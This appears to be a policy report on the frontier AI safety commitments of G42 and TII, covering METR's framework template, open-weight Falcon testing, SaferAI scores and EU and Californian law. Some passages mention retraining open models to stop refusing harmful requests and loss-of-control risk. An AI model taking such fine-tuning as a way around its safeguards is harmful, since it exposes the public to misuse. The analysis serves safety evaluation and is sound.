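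A framework is how a developer would show that its models remain below the danger level, and for a developer in TII's position it need not cost much. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for exactly this case. It treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below set limits on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
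2. It scores well below leading models of early 2024 and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous skills.
3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

One of the suggested tests is ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. TII would choose a limit significantly below scores like these, publish Falcon's score with each release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months. If a model failed any of the three conditions, TII would have to begin fuller testing and prepare stronger safeguards.

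Falcon-H1R might exceed a limit based on 2024 scores, especially in mathematics or programming, while remaining far behind the best models of 2026. TII would then have to do more work, but it would also have learned something it needed to know before release.

The narrow reading is a reasonable guide to which developers should run expensive laboratory studies, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. Without any test results, outsiders have to trust that TII is behind the frontier.

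### Testing before the weights are public

The timing of these tests matters more for TII than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because TII cannot recall a released model. Suppose TII discovers, a month after release, that a new way of prompting Falcon produces dangerous laboratory advice. It can take down its download page and release a safer version, but the old copies will still work. It also can't withdraw permission to use them, because the Falcon 2 licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". TII has more control over Falcon-Emirati in Falcon Chat, as long as it does not also release the weights.

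People can also alter an open-weight model by training it to stop refusing harmful requests or teaching it specialist knowledge it lacked. Anyone can download most Falcon models, whereas an attacker would first have to steal the weights of a closed model. TII would therefore need to test what others could plausibly turn Falcon into, as well as how it behaves at release. METR's template covers this in its fuller tests, where the developer must imitate an attacker who has the weights and code. The methods, which include training the model to attempt harmful tasks, are much the same as in G42's in-depth tests.

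Even careful tests can miss abilities that users later discover. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Under METR's template, developers also repeat the fuller tests at least every six months to catch improvements that people make after a model's original training. If a later test went badly, TII could do little more than warn people, so a wider margin than a closed developer's would be sensible.

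Because Falcon's weights are open, independent researchers can download the model, retrain it and run the biology and hacking tests themselves, usually more thoroughly than they could with a closed model. This outside testing could partly make up for the missing framework, but unless TII gives researchers early access, it can start only after the weights are public.

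## How outside groups have judged the two signatories

Outside groups have mostly judged the safety of G42 and TII by what the two have published, even though anyone can download Falcon and test it. G42 has done fairly well because it has published a detailed framework. TII has no framework, so it has mostly gone ungraded.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced grades for all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Anthropic's B- was the highest. Six organisations got an F, and ten had failed to carry out at least one part of the pledge in public. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, which is consistent with G42's failure to define "critical damage".

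The announcement gives no grade for G42 or TII, but their rough positions can be inferred. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, the tracker rated six firms as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including G42, are among the twelve publishers of frameworks that METR counted in December 2025. The other six are TII, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI. These are very probably the six that fell short, which means that TII very probably received an F and G42 very probably met the commitments at least partly.

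G42's result is harder to determine. The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short in some way, and since both have frameworks, they presumably account for two of the four partial results. The other eight companies, including G42, would then share six full results and two partial ones. G42 therefore more likely than not received a full result, but even full compliance earned a B- at best.

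### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study is far more detailed. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which makes 780 scores. For each score they published their reasoning, any relevant quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement. The scale runs from 0% for a subject the company never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two others reviewed all the scores.

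The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks.

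| Dimension | G42 | Median of all twelve | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 17% | 16% | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% |
| Analysis | 18% | 17% | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| Treatment | 24% | 21% | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% |

G42's overall score is the average of its scores on four dimensions, (17 + 18 + 24 + 38) / 4 = 24.25, which rounds to 24%. It came third largely because of its 38% for governance. On the other three dimensions alone, G42 averages just under 20% and would come fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

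A score of 24% is less bad than it sounds, because SaferAI based its criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. SaferAI describes the benchmark as aspirational, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54%. Comparing the score with those of other AI companies is therefore more informative than measuring its distance from 100%.

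G42 scored 90% on each of five criteria: its management risk committee, external audits, channels for employees to report concerns, security objectives, and information sharing with industry and government. Together these contribute about 5.5 points, nearly a quarter of its total. The committee is the Frontier AI Governance Board, and no other company scored above 25% on that criterion. SaferAI liked that each of G42's security levels describes the attacker it must withstand.

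G42 scored zero on risk ownership because it names no executive as the owner of each risk. Its framework also gives the board of directors no role in overseeing risk decisions, and G42 was one of seven companies out of twelve to score zero on board oversight. This would be one of the easier gaps to fix, since Martin Edelman already sits on both the board of directors and the Governance Board, and the criterion carries the same weight as external audits. G42 also scored zero on having outsiders repeat its capability tests, so the results come only from its own staff.

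Loss of control is the risk that an AI system causes harm through its own actions rather than through a person's misuse. SaferAI also gave G42 a zero for having no credible plans to develop evidence that a capable model would not do this. xAI, Naver and Cohere had no such plans either. The median score for this group of measures was 6%, so G42 shares the weakness with most of the industry. G42's framework covers only biological and cyber misuse, which explains the omission.

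### Written promises and actual conduct

SaferAI scored what companies had written, and the criterion on external audits shows how much difference that makes. Governance is 25% of the total score, audits are 20% of governance, and external audits are half of that:

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.025

The criterion is therefore worth 2.5 points out of 100. G42 scored 90% on it, which adds 2.25 points to its total whether or not an audit takes place.

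Without them, G42 would fall to 22.0, just ahead of Meta's 21.25. The Governance Board earns G42 another 1.4 points as a risk committee, but by October 2025 G42 was describing a committee with a different name and no listed members. If G42 lost those points too, it would have about 20.6, slightly behind Meta and roughly level with Google DeepMind. Its third place depends on two arrangements that outsiders can't confirm are working as described.

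That test is somewhat unfair to G42, because the other companies keep full credit for their own promises, and some of them would also lose points if tested the same way. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a thin public document would score too low. A high score also doesn't show that the promised procedures are good. A company could set its thresholds too high, or hire an auditor with little expertise, and still score well.

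Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) achieved the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the study offers two possible explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. Alternatively, companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish.

For G42, the evidence so far leans towards the second explanation. When G42 announced its framework, it said it would share "key safety insights and risk assessments" in its transparency report, but the report it published eight months later had no threshold result for any model. Eight months is a short time to build a testing programme, though, and a second report with results would change this assessment considerably.

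### SaferAI's conflict of interest

SaferAI helped write the framework that it later ranked third, and it discloses this several times in the study. Its involvement could have made its marking lenient, but it published its reasoning, so readers can check for this.

G42's 90% for external audits is perhaps the most questionable score. Anthropic got 75%, partly because its outside reviews check only whether it follows procedure, but G42's audits are likewise meant to check compliance. SaferAI also gave G42 credit for promising to seek expert advice on its capability and safeguard assessments, although it notes elsewhere that G42 will do so only "as deemed appropriate". However, G42 promises a separate annual review of whether its framework is good enough, which could justify scoring it above Anthropic. Reducing G42's score to 75% would lower its total only slightly, by less than 0.4 points.

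G42 also scored 50% on outside validation of its risk models because it had consulted METR and SaferAI itself about which dangers to cover. This added exactly one point to its overall score. Anthropic and xAI received the same score on this criterion, so G42 wasn't obviously given special treatment, but it is awkward for an assessor to count its own advice as outside validation.

The study takes its criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, and three people who wrote that proposal also worked on the study. G42 therefore had help with its framework from the organisation that later chose the criteria for judging it. This could have raised its score even if every judgment was fair, and the published reasoning can't show whether another group would have chosen different criteria. The choice of criteria clearly affects rankings. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind,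 while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Still, SaferAI was hard on G42 in many places. It gave the wording of the thresholds 25% and their numerical precision 10%, because G42 sets no test scores for them. It also criticised G42 for not explaining why it left out chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. Favouritism would have to have added about three points to G42's score to explain its lead over Meta, and about six to explain its lead over the median. Three points is conceivable, especially if the choice of criteria helped, but six seems unlikely. G42's framework is therefore probably better than most, but its third place is much less certain.

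### TII's missing score

SaferAI scored only published frameworks, which makes sense for a study of what frameworks contain, so TII has no score. A footnote lists TII among six signatories that have not published frameworks "despite their commitments".

Still, the result is odd, because the study's abstract names Cohere, which published a framework as promised, as the lowest scorer, at 8%, while TII published none and so has no score for journalists to quote or its leaders to explain. If SaferAI had given all six non-publishers a zero, the median would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%. The Midas Project avoided this problem by starting from the list of signatories instead of the list of documents.

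Having no framework should arguably attract more attention than having a weak one. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the announcement of the commitments, observes that people mostly noticed which companies had safety frameworks and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. If so, TII's failure to publish one should stand out, but only if people think to ask about TII.

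Mistral AI, like TII, is an original signatory without a framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave Mistral a failing grade in its index in July 2026. Being included in the index brought Mistral bad publicity that TII avoided.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight leading companies, but not G42 or TII. The index considers much more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in the December 2025 edition, so including G42 could have filled some of the gaps in SaferAI's assessment of the company. For the July 2026 edition, Axios reported a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No result for G42 or TII has been found in that edition or in any other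 index from 2026.

It makes sense for groups with limited staff to concentrate on the leading companies. As a result, the most detailed assessment of the two Abu Dhabi developers covers only one of them, and only what it has promised.

### European and Californian law

Two laws could give safety frameworks more legal force. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires the provider to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

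The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, including one headquartered in Abu Dhabi. Training compute and revenue matter more than location. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, although the European Commission can designate smaller models too. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and its duty to publish a framework applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

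Falcon appears to fall below both limits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

That is under half of the European threshold and less than 4% of the Californian one. The largest Falcon-H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, would have needed about 49 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is probably more than TII used. If TII did train a model above that threshold, releasing the weights openly would not exempt it from the duties on systemic risk.

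G42 is more likely than the Technology Innovation Institute to fall under these laws, given its investors and its data-centre business. It could plausibly meet California's revenue test, but it would also have to train a model above the 10²⁶ limit, and its business would presumably need some connection to the state.

If SB 53 did apply, G42's detailed promises could become a legal risk, since missing an annual audit might count as a violation. G42 would then have a reason to weaken its wording, because a company that had promised only to "consider" an audit would have little to violate. xAI weakened its commitments in this way between February and August 2025, replacing several firm ones with "may" and dropping its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. TII would face a simpler legal problem, because SB 53 would require it to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.
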